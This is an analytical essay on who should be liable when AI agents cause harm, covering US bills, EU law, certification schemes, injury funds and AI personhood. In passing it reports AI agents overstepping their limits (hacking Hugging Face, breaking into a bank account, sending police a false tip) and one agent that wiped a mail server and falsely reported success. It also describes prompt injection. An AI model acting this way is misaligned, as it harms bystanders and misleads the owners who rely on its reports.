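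The Reuters version is more reliable. Emergent sells software for building websites and apps, and its article dates the meeting to 14 November, a day after Reuters reported it. Emergent is also the only source that mentions twelve months. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, also describes an effort to get critical sectors to report cyberattacks, and adds that the American law on sharing information about cyberattacks was due to expire in December. Newsroom America lists a summary by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute, of the task force's "recommendations on cyberattack liability", so some advice probably did go to agencies.

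On either account the advice concerns only penalties from regulators, and it leaves each agency to decide how much to reduce them. A hospital that reported a break-in might avoid a fine, but patients whose records had leaked could still sue it. It matters a great deal whether the protected company suffered the attack or built the model that carried it out. Fining the hospital may discourage it from asking for help, whereas a fine is one of the few consequences the developer faces if the victim can't afford to sue.

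*The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a survey of policies on AI agents by Americans for Responsible Innovation, sets out the argument behind shields of this kind. If a company gets immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure, it can in principle be open about its practices without handing evidence to its opponents in court. American aviation has used a limited version of this exchange for decades. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental breach of the rules can avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but passengers he has injured can still sue him.

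Recent AI incidents give the argument only partial support. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the governments involved months after the events, but *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company seems to have found the incidents only recently, while going back through its logs. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim. Immunity can encourage a company to report what it knows, but it does little about incidents the company hasn't noticed. In those cases fear of liability might even be more effective, because it gives the company a reason to watch its agents more closely.

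A month earlier, on 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure, the task force itself had told companies to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate delay but did not specify any consequences.

### The case for ordinary liability

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability law will keep AI safer than new rules would. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Their argument is a good one, because a regulator has to guess in advance which precautions will matter, and AI products change every few months. A developer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to look for whatever precautions work, including ones no regulator has thought of. A court then rules after the event,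 with evidence from witnesses and documents.

Current law falls short of Bessent's sentence because it holds creators liable for only some of what they build, usually when somebody can prove carelessness or a defect. Weil's warning is about the harm this leaves uncovered. Eastland reports that other legal experts also doubt that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. Damages also come only after the harm, and only if the company still has money. Character.AI, the defendant in the *Garcia* case, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Anyone who accepts Bessent's principle has a reason to change the law, and several members of Congress have proposed changes.

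### Bills that would make suits easier

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would write product liability for AI into federal law. It would treat developers and deployers separately, create a federal right to sue, and restrict terms that unfairly limit liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability. A plaintiff claiming defective design would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible. She could also use circumstantial evidence to support an inference of a defect, which would help if she can't see inside the model. A deployer that substantially altered or misused a system could also be liable. In the dental patient's case, the bill would confirm that the agent is a product, a point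 she would currently have to argue.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded to the hacking incidents with a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley compared agents to any other product and said that whoever makes one recklessly should answer for a crashed emergency room or a bank that can't pay its customers.

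Descriptions of the bill differ on how badly a company must behave before it is liable. Roll Call says the bill covers developers who design recklessly and users who deploy recklessly, while Stanciuc says developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Reckless people know of a serious risk and ignore it, which is much harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable care. If the bill requires recklessness, it adds little for victims who could already sue for negligence, and would mainly expose companies to criminal penalties. If it requires reasonable limits, it gives victims a standard aimed specifically at hacking. Either version would fill part of Weil's gap, because prosecutors and plaintiffs would no longer have to prove that someone at the company intended the particular break-in, but the bill would not make a careful developer liable.

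Trahan released a draft of her CLAIM Act in October 2026, four months after the House draft that had preserved common-law suits. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as helping people harmed by AI to claim damages. The draft would make developers strictly liable to third parties, such as Hugging Face or the dental patient, who never agreed to the developer's terms and had no chance to refuse the risk.

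All these bills are also carve-outs, because they single out one industry, though for harsher treatment. They keep AI cases in the ordinary courts but change the liability rules, and the Hawley–Murphy bill also changes the penalty.

### Strict liability and open models

Strict liability would relieve the victim of the most expensive part of her case, because no expert would need to reconstruct what the company knew about its training methods two years earlier. It may also encourage safety in ways that negligence can't. In a negligence case, a court can judge whether a developer ran a standard test, but it can hardly decide whether the company should have spent another six months on research that might have produced a better test, or should have put off training the model. A developer that pays for all the harm has to weigh those choices itself.

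Kahn mentions three drawbacks of strict liability. It might not work, it could curtail open-source development, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Strict liability could fail because the developer has no money or because the victim can't find out which model attacked her. A hacked company, for example, may see only that something entered its network very quickly. A developer that must pay for a law firm's misuse of its model has a reason to stop selling to law firms and offer legal services itself, so that it controls how people use the model. Safety might improve, but fewer companies would control more of the economy.

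Open models, which anyone can download, run privately and modify, are the hardest case. A developer that offers a model only through its own website can watch for abuse, cut off a user or correct a fault. The developer of an open model can do none of this for copies people have already downloaded, and may have earned nothing from those copies. If developers were strictly liable for whatever strangers did with altered copies, many universities and small companies would probably stop releasing models. Researchers who examine the internal workings of models would have fewer to study, and customers would have fewer alternatives to the largest companies.

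Open models are hard to control, which is also the best argument for including them in the rule. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned that powerful open models will bring a "tidal wave" of cybersecurity problems. His company competes with their makers, so his warning deserves some caution, but a model that nobody can recall is more dangerous in the wrong hands than one its owner can switch off. Exempting every open model would therefore free some of the riskiest products from the rule. A narrower exemption could protect developers whose models have little capacity for hacking or weapons work, or excuse a developer once someone else has substantially altered its model. Both would need definitions, and the second would lead to disputes over how much alteration is enough.

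### The European Union's general rule

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a special liability rule for AI, the AI Liability Directive. It would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

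The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products of every kind put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court can presume it. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so a volunteer's model is exempt, but a company that builds the model into a paid product may be liable for it.

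Because the same rule covers a chatbot and a toaster, lawyers don't need to argue about what counts as an AI developer. But a general rule also has gaps. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data, not for purely financial loss. The dental patient would have trouble recovering for her lost flat. Hugging Face could not have used the directive because it is a company and because the models that attacked it were experimental ones that OpenAI had not put on the market. Both would need to rely on national law, where they would usually have to prove fault.

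### Who is covered

The American proposals differ in which cases they cover, and this often matters more than the rule itself. The RISE Act's protection depends on who was using the product and why. The developer may be immune if a doctor asks an AI model about a patient's drug dose, but not if the patient asks the same model the same question at home. The Senate negotiators would cover only the most advanced models, which Reuters took to mean those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Illinois bill uses the cost of training, which is easy to check but only a proxy for danger, much as the ability to read was a proxy for being a cleric. Because computing gets cheaper, a model that costs $100 million to train one year may cost far less a few years later and be just as capable of harm.

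A start-up would benefit from falling below a threshold for audits, but under the Illinois bill, falling below the bill's threshold would leave it fully liable for a disaster that a larger rival could cause without paying damages. A shield that depends on size could therefore favour the companies best able to buy insurance.

Thresholds based on the amount of harm also make it impossible to know in advance whether an incident will be covered. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* describes a draft that would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. That draft concerns the government's power to stop a model, not lawsuits, but a liability threshold that high would exclude most of what AI agents have done so far. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to state officials, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell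 below even the threshold for California's existing duty to report AI incidents. Bonta could still sue over the attack, because unfair competition and public nuisance law set no minimum number of deaths.

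## Expert tribunals, industry bodies and compensation funds

Most of the bills in Congress would change the liability rules but leave AI cases with ordinary judges. Other proposals would have private experts certify that a developer had been careful, let the industry enforce its own standards, or pay injured people from a fund. Someone like the dental patient would want to know who appoints and pays the people making these decisions, and whether she can appeal. In New Spain, for comparison, an accused priest's own bishop appointed the judge.

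### California's certification law

An early version of California's SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to inspect AI models and certify that their developers had taken "heightened care". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of the March 2025 version, explains that certification would have given both the developer and companies using the model a defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in the certified software that drives its cars, puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer.

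The committee warned that the defence would discourage companies from examining certified models, because they might find dangers that made a later accident look intentional. It also expected certifiers competing for customers to lower their standards.

Under the bill, the attorney general had to designate at least one certifier and could not amend a certifier's plan, and each certifier would audit its own independence. Fathom, the organization sponsoring the bill, estimated that only a handful of bodies, including itself, were likely to qualify. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade group, opposed the bill, objecting that it kept industry out of the certifying bodies. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group, also opposed it, arguing that courts could already take a developer's compliance with good safety standards into account. If so, the bill's defence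 would have mattered most to developers that had complied with bad standards.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, so a court would assume that a certified developer had been careful until someone produced evidence to the contrary. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records that the Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10–0. The presumption would have given developers only limited extra help, because a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to produce evidence of carelessness, and it might have made no difference in a strict liability claim.

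Governor Gavin Newsom signed a still weaker version on 9 September 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), calls the certifiers independent verification organizations and gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating them. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit performed under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can therefore show its audit to a jury, and the plaintiff can reply that the auditor never tested for the failure that hurt her. The trial lawyers had said courts could do much the same without a new law.

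The statute protects auditors' independence better in how they are appointed than in how they are paid. A state agency designates the auditors and must write procedures for removing those with conflicts of interest. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed a companion bill creating a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. But the audited company may pay its auditor "at reasonable market rates", provided the fee doesn't depend on the result, so an auditor that reports problems could still lose the next contract. The statute gives outsiders no procedure for appealing against an audit, so an injured person would have to challenge it in her own lawsuit.

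There is good evidence from pollution auditing that this kind of payment matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists gave some factories randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central pool. Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected polluted less. The researchers also had other inspectors recheck the auditors' readings, and later paid auditors for accuracy, so it is unclear from the experiment how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

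### Dean Ball's case for private governance

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes a detailed case for certifiers of this kind. Dean Ball was a fellow at Fathom at the time, though he wrote that the views were his own. Under his plan, developers could volunteer for oversight by a government-authorized private body, which would check that they met a heightened standard of care. In return, they would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models. Claims under civil rights and consumer protection laws would survive. It seems that a claim by Hugging Face would too, because no customer was involved in that attack.

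Ball prefers private bodies mainly because he expects a single government regulator to work badly. Agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and inspecting advanced AI probably requires using it. Congress also underfunds work that both parties support. His example is the federal office that enforces export controls on AI chips, which relies on outdated computer systems. He also worries that a central regulator would give doctors, lawyers and teachers, who all stand to lose work to AI, one place to lobby for restrictions. Finally, developers need to share safety information but fear antitrust investigations if they do it directly, so a neutral intermediary would be useful.

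Ball proposes several competing certifiers, and asks how many other goods of similar value society entrusts to a monopoly. Competition usually improves a product because the buyer wants quality, but a developer buying certification mainly wants protection from lawsuits, and the people a careless inspection would harm have no part in the purchase. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the top ratings proved worthless. Ball recognizes the danger of a race to the bottom and relies partly on government oversight of the certifiers to prevent it. But officials would need enough expertise to recognize a bad inspection, and he doubts that government can easily keep up with the technology. His best answer is probably that supervising a few certifiers takes fewer people than inspecting every developer.

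In a 2025 essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball imagined a system closer to a separate court. AI systems would negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent, setting out who would pay for which kinds of harm. A florist might get generous terms and a hospital much stricter ones. Private bodies, some of them automated, could review and enforce the contracts, with the ordinary courts available if needed. Taking part would shield developers from tort claims.

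A reader replied that the hardest liability cases involve people who have no contract with anyone. Ball's contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but the bystanders would have no say in the amount. The dental patient would depend on terms that the practice and the developer had negotiated, and perhaps on a tribunal they had chosen. The objection seems decisive against using contracts to replace her claim, but not against using them to divide the cost of compensation between the two companies.

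### An industry regulator for AI

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a self-regulatory organization for AI, modelled on the brokerage industry's Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, and the new body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator that oversees FINRA. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just published a similar proposal for independent technical experts to review models, with the industry paying. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who seldom agree, both praised it. Nobody had yet explained how the government's version would be funded or what it would test.

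The idea returned in the autumn in a vaguer form. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September encourages the companies to meet regularly to set safety standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, predicted that the White House task force would implicitly approve the companies forming a self-regulatory organization. The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, oversaw FINRA when he ran the SEC. The task force has not announced such a decision. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI.

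Nguyen wrote that nobody would trust the six companies to define safety and judge their own compliance. He would add members from hospitals, banks, government laboratories and public-interest groups. If the organization rejected their advice, these members could object publicly or take the matter to a government overseer. That would give outsiders some influence over the standards but wouldn't help a member of the public who thought a company had broken them.

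FINRA has the same limitation. A broker it disciplines can appeal inside the organization, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. A customer who thinks FINRA should have punished a broker has no equivalent appeal. To recover money, the customer usually has to use arbitration that FINRA itself runs, because brokers write this into their contracts. The customer can insist on arbitrators without ties to the industry. This protects the customer, but a court will overturn the arbitrators' award only on narrow grounds such as corruption. Customers win damages in fewer than half of the cases that arbitrators decide, but most claims settle first, so this figure is poor evidence for or against bias. An AI body could set standards without affecting access to the ordinary courts, but if it also copied FINRA's arbitration, people with a contract would lose that access.

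### The auditors due by 31 December

The September accord also commits companies to outside audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models, partly to stop them getting into other people's systems, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An external auditor assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirement.

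At a meeting with the task force on 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract before anyone had inspected a model.

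Each company will hire and presumably pay its own auditor. Directors will receive the findings, and the accord gives outsiders no right to challenge the findings. An injured person who sued might obtain an audit report as evidence, which could be very useful if it showed that directors knew of a fault and did not fix it. Unlike SB 813's first version, the accord does not weaken her claim.

### Two federal injury programs

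The United States has run two special forums for people injured by medical products, with very different results. Lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the market in the early 1980s. In 1986 Congress created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which covers routine vaccines such as those for measles and flu. The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, based on a 2005 law, covers products used in declared emergencies, including the COVID-19 vaccines. In 2021, two people with the same shoulder injury had to apply to different programs if one was injured by a flu vaccination and the other by a COVID-19 vaccination.

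Both programs are no-fault funds. The figures below come from the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that administers them, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| | Routine vaccines | Pandemic countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | More than 28,000 from 1988 to mid-2025 | More than 13,000 by June 2024, nearly all about COVID-19 |
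| Decided claims found eligible for payment | Nearly half | About 3 per cent |
| Time taken | Usually two years or more | Undecided in about three quarters of cases by June 2024 |
| Who decides | A special master, whom federal judges appoint | Officials of the health department |
| Appeal | To a judge, then to a federal appeals court | Reconsideration inside the department, with no court review |
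| Legal fees | The fund pays, often even if the claim fails | The applicant pays |

In the vaccine program, the health department is the defendant, and a special master (a specialist judge at the US Court of Federal Claims) hears both sides. An official table lists injuries and the period after vaccination within which each must begin. If the applicant's injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise she must prove that it did, usually with medical experts. In the countermeasures program, the health department decides the claim itself. The applicant must file within a year of receiving the product, whereas the vaccine program allows three years from the first symptom. She can recover medical costs and lost income that nobody else has covered, but nothing for pain and suffering.

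Applicants rejected by the countermeasures program also have almost no other remedy, because the 2005 law makes manufacturers and pharmacists immune from suit except for wilful misconduct. The RISE Act's exception is broader and would preserve suits for recklessness too.

The vaccine program has serious faults. Congress gave special masters 240 days to decide a case, but auditors found in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. The law limits the court to eight special masters, however many people apply. It also caps payments for pain and suffering at $250,000, the same amount as in 1986.

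The health secretary is the defendant in every claim and can also revise the table of presumed injuries. Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old in 1992 when she began having seizures within a day of a vaccination. A month before her parents applied in 1995, the secretary's new regulations removed her seizure disorder from the table, and with it the presumption that would have helped them most. A neutral special master rejected the claim but awarded the family $126,800 for legal fees and costs. They then used their right to refuse the decision and sue the manufacturer, Wyeth. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled that the 1986 law barred suits over a vaccine's design.

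Some of the gap between half and 3 per cent must come from the mix of claims, so it is not a measure of fairness. COVID-19 vaccines were new, so doctors knew less about what injuries they could cause, and the large publicity effort around them may have attracted many weak claims. The vaccine program pays lawyers for a failed claim only if it had a reasonable basis, which gives them a reason to turn hopeless cases away. People applying to the countermeasures program often had no lawyer to warn them that a medical record was missing or a deadline had passed. The vaccine program also settles many claims without the government accepting that the vaccine was responsible. The backlog is harder to excuse, because people waiting for a decision cannot ask a judge for one.

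### One pool for nuclear accidents

Ball's essay suggests the nuclear industry's insurance system as a possible model for AI catastrophes. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover the worst accident a reactor might cause. Each large plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. Under the law, Congress would then consider what else to do.

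The act makes compensation simpler without creating a special judge. The pool covers whoever is responsible, including a company that supplied a faulty valve, so victims don't have to work out which firm to pursue. A federal court near the accident hears all the claims, mostly under state law, and its decisions can be appealed in the usual way. In the most serious accidents, operators also give up the defence that they were careful. A similar pool for harm caused by AI agents would spare victims the argument between developer and deployer over who was to blame.

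The only major test was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers set up a local office within days and gave evacuated families money for living expenses. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, far below the limit. Suits by people who said that radiation had made them ill lasted for about two decades, and the courts rejected them for lack of evidence that the plaintiffs had received a large enough dose. The pool helped with losses that were easy to prove, but having money available didn't settle whether radiation had caused the illnesses.

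Claims in the United States have never approached the cap. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has passed ten trillion yen, several times the American limit, so a comparable accident in the United States would leave victims dependent on Congress for the rest. Price-Anderson is partly a subsidy, because operators don't pay to insure the largest losses.

It also gives operators a reason to watch one another, because each would have to help pay for an accident at another operator's plant. After Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and presses the worst performers to improve. This may be a better model than FINRA for an AI industry body. Developers who owed money for each other's accidents would want strict inspections, whereas they might prefer lenient ones if they only wrote standards together. This assumes they could agree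 on what to inspect. Reactors are much easier to inspect than AI models because they change slowly and run in known places.

### The General Indian Court of New Spain

Special forums can also protect the weak. New Spain's General Indian Court, which took shape between 1585 and 1607, was for the people who had suffered most from Spanish rule. Indian villages had found the ordinary courts slow and ruinously expensive. Royal officials concluded that quick, inexpensive decisions would serve the villagers better, and extended to them the protection the law already gave people it classed as "miserable". The viceroy heard cases himself, with a legal adviser, and a dissatisfied party could appeal to the Audiencia. Outsiders were suspicious of the clergy's fuero because it let clergy judge their fellow clergy, whereas the judge in the General Indian Court was a royal official from outside the Indian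 community.

Indian taxpayers financed the court with a levy of half a real a year, a sixteenth of a peso. The money paid the salaries of lawyers and clerks, who would otherwise have charged each village for every petition. The levy worked like insurance, and the historian Woodrow Borah titled his book on the court *Justice by Insurance*. Most people who paid in a given year had no case, but they could call on a lawyer if a landowner took their water or an official demanded illegal labour. Spaniards who benefited from such practices opposed the court, which suggests that it sometimes hindered them.

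The vaccine program raises its money in a similar way. Each vaccine is taxed 75 cents for every disease it prevents, so the tax on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25. Manufacturers pay the tax and include it in the price, so families, insurers and public health programs bear much of the cost, just as Indian households paid for their own court. Small, regular charges make it possible to support claimants before their cases are decided. The half real paid only for legal help, whereas the vaccine tax also pays compensation.

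Neither charge gives a potential wrongdoer much reason to behave better. Spaniards who seized village land did not pay the half real, and the vaccine tax is the same for safer and riskier vaccines. An AI fund financed by a flat charge on subscriptions would have this problem too. A charge that rose with a developer's record of accidents would be better, though new models would have no record.

A cheap court also couldn't make up for the other burdens of colonial society, where Indians still owed tribute and labour. The court closed in 1820, when the restored Cádiz constitution made Indians formally equal and sent them to the ordinary judges, where they no longer had salaried lawyers.

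### Fees, appeals and funding

Paying for the claimant's lawyer is the best-supported feature. The vaccine program and the General Indian Court both did it, but the countermeasures program does not. It should also help in AI cases, where expert witnesses are expensive. Paying lawyers for reasonable claims that fail would matter as much as paying them for successful ones, because few lawyers will take a case whose result they can't predict.

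The right to appeal to a judge outside the body that made the decision probably also helps. Officials who expect a judge to read their reasons have to give some, even when few people appeal. The vaccine program and the Indian court both allowed such appeals, while FINRA's arbitration allows very little review and the countermeasures program allows none. For the same reason, it seems important that someone other than the defendant appoints the judge, though the Bruesewitz case suggests that this is not the only thing to look at. A fund for AI injuries would need a list of harms that qualify, and developers would lobby over what the list included.

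This is very little evidence for designing a new institution. The two injury programs differ in their judges, deadlines, fees, appeals and standards of proof, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one difference. No outcome data exist to compare the General Indian Court with the courts it replaced, and Price-Anderson has dealt with only one large accident. Vaccines also suit a fund unusually well because officials know which products it covers and how many doses people received, and most injuries appear within weeks. By contrast, a person harmed by an AI agent may not know whose agent it was. Congress could improve the evidence by moving COVID-19 vaccine claims into the older program, as several bills have proposed. Researchers could then see how claims for similar injuries turned out when claimants had a lawyer, a judge and a right of appeal.

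## Treating AI systems as the responsible party

The dental patient who lost her flat after an AI agent broke into her bank account has no claim under American law if the practice and the developer were both careful. Some lawyers would fill this gap, which Weil warned about, by holding the agent itself responsible for the break-in, but they mean different things by this. The law could impose duties on the agent, so that a court could find that it had acted unlawfully. It could require someone to set money aside in the agent's name to pay for her loss. Or it could give the agent full legal personhood, including rights of its own.

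The law can give someone duties, assets or rights without giving them all three. A baby can inherit a house but owes nobody a duty of care. Courts in the American South tried enslaved people for murder, although the law did not let enslaved people own property.

### Electronic persons

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament voted 396 to 123 to ask the European Commission for rules on robots. Its resolution listed several options to study, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It also suggested that in the long run the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution did not explain where a robot would get the money or whether it would have any rights, so it was unclear whether an electronic person would be little more than a registered insurance policy or a new kind of person.

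Critics took it to mean a new kind of person. In April 2018, 156 specialists in robotics, law and ethics from 14 European countries published an open letter against the idea. They argued that a robot could not have the status of a human being, because human rights would come with it. They also argued that a robot could not have the status of a company or a trust, because people direct a company and a trust needs a human trustee.

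The Commission never proposed the status. An expert group it had appointed concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because existing persons or bodies could and should answer for the harm. In October 2020 the Parliament reversed its position and said that any change to liability law should start by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

Some scholars still defend full personhood, though compensation is not their main concern. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems with their own goals would be less dangerous if they could own property, make contracts and sue for damages, because they would then have more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them. The argument depends on the systems having fairly stable goals that money helps them reach.

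### Duties without rights

The Institute for Law & AI wants developers to build AI agents that refuse to break the law for the people they work for. But the institute's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that the law imposes duties only on persons, so an agent told to follow the law has no more legal duties to follow than a cow does. It proposes making agents "legal actors", which would owe duties but have no rights.

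An easier alternative is what LawAI calls the fictive approach. A court would treat an AI agent as having broken the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. This needs no new legal category, and lawyers already reason in a similar way when they call a king's acts unlawful even though he is immune from prosecution.

LawAI prefers actual duties mainly because it expects comparing AI agents with humans to become harder. An agent might copy itself, delegate work to the copies, deal with hundreds of people at once and then erase its memory. A jury would have to decide whether a human who did all this would have broken the law, even though no human could do it. The fictive approach also fails for any law written only for AI. If Congress forbade agents to copy themselves onto outside servers, the offence would have no human equivalent.

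Giving AI agents actual duties would also make employer-style liability possible, because a deployer could be held liable when its agent breached one. If the law gave the dental practice's agent a duty to stay out of other people's accounts, the patient could show that the agent had breached it and recover damages from the practice. The practice would pay, not the agent, so this version would not protect anyone from liability.

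It is less clear that the agent needs duties for this, because a legislature could make deployers liable whenever an agent does something that would be a wrong if an employee did it. LawAI accepts that this fictive approach could work here too, but counts it as an additional change to the law. Creating a new class of legal actors is probably a bigger change. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin instead describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions, and would judge the humans who operate them by objective standards of conduct.

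LawAI takes no position on whether agents should eventually have rights, but presents it as an advantage that rights would be easier to grant to something the law already recognized. Anyone who fears full personhood could reasonably see this as a reason to stop at the fictive approach.

### A fund in the agent's name

In *Agentes basados en IA con capacidad ejecutiva autónoma*, the Peruvian lawyer Ramos-Zaga (2026) makes the most detailed proposal for giving agents assets. He is concerned with agents that can act on valuable things but cannot judge the consequences. In one experiment he cites, a stranger pressed an agent to delete a confidential email. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it reset its owner's local mail server and reported success, but the email remained on the provider's platform.

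The owner may have little chance of preventing this. A language model processes its owner's instructions and a stranger's text in the same way, so a stranger can hide commands in a message (prompt injection). Ramos-Zaga cites success rates of 50 to 84 per cent for such attacks, depending on the system. He concludes that continuous supervision is impossible even for a careful owner.

Ramos-Zaga then tests the liability rules of the continental European codes against such an agent. The rules on employers assume a human assistant, and in Germany an employer escapes liability by proving that it chose and supervised the assistant with care. Italy's rule on dangerous activities fits better, because the operator must prove that it took every suitable precaution. Ramos-Zaga objects that nobody could prove this about prompt injection, so the rule would amount to a disguised ban on using agents. That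 seems too pessimistic, since many countries make airlines pay for damage on the ground however careful they were, and airlines still operate by buying insurance.

His solution is a status he calls limited technical subjectivity. A deployer that let an agent change things of value without a human approving each step would have to buy liability insurance and pay into a separate fund for that agent. The payment into the fund would depend on what the agent could access, such as files or bank accounts, and on how many outsiders it dealt with. A customer service chatbot that could only talk would need neither the fund nor the insurance. A human representative would manage the fund and handle claims, and the agent would have no rights and could not sue.

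The dental patient would claim on the fund first, apparently without having to prove that anyone was careless. If her loss exceeded the fund and the insurance, the developer and the practice would owe the rest according to how much each had contributed to the loss. The developer would be liable if it had documented the model's limits badly or if the model was easier to hijack than the state of the art allowed, and the practice would be liable if it had skipped available safeguards. The fund would cover only economic loss, so she would get nothing from it for distress.

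This would compensate many victims who now get nothing, but Weil's gap would remain for losses above the fund's limit. If both companies had been careful, neither would owe the remainder under the new rules. Ramos-Zaga would leave existing law in force, so an Italian victim could still rely on the rule about dangerous activities, while an American victim would usually have to prove negligence.

Ramos-Zaga bases his model on Roman law. An enslaved man who ran a business often had a *peculium*, a fund that he managed but his master legally owned. People who traded with him could recover from the master up to the value of the fund. This precedent suits an AI agent that buys and sells, but it fits less well when an agent does damage. If an enslaved person injured someone or destroyed property, the master had to either pay the damages, even if they exceeded the peculium, or hand the enslaved person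 over to the victim. Handing over a copy of a hijacked AI agent would do little to compensate someone whose flat it had damaged.

### The shield objection

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against AI personhood in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They feared that people would use artificial persons to avoid their own liabilities, and that the artificial persons would violate other people's rights with nobody accountable. With some steps made explicit, the objection runs as follows:

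1. An AI system can pay only from assets that somebody has given it.
2. Its owners decide how much to give it, and giving it little costs them less.
3. Penalties may not deter the system, because it may have nothing that it minds losing.
4. If the system is the liable party, its owners do not owe what it cannot pay.
5. Therefore victims go unpaid, and the people who could have prevented the harm have less reason to do so.

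The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and something close to it has already happened without any AI. The International Tin Council was an organization of governments that bought tin to keep the price up. In October 1985 it ran out of money, owing banks and metal brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued the member governments, but the House of Lords held in 1989 that the council was a separate legal person and that its debts were its own. The governments, which included some of the richest states in the world, eventually settled for £182.5 million, a fraction of the total. The creditors were professionals who could have asked for guarantees before they lent, whereas the dental patient had no chance to do so.

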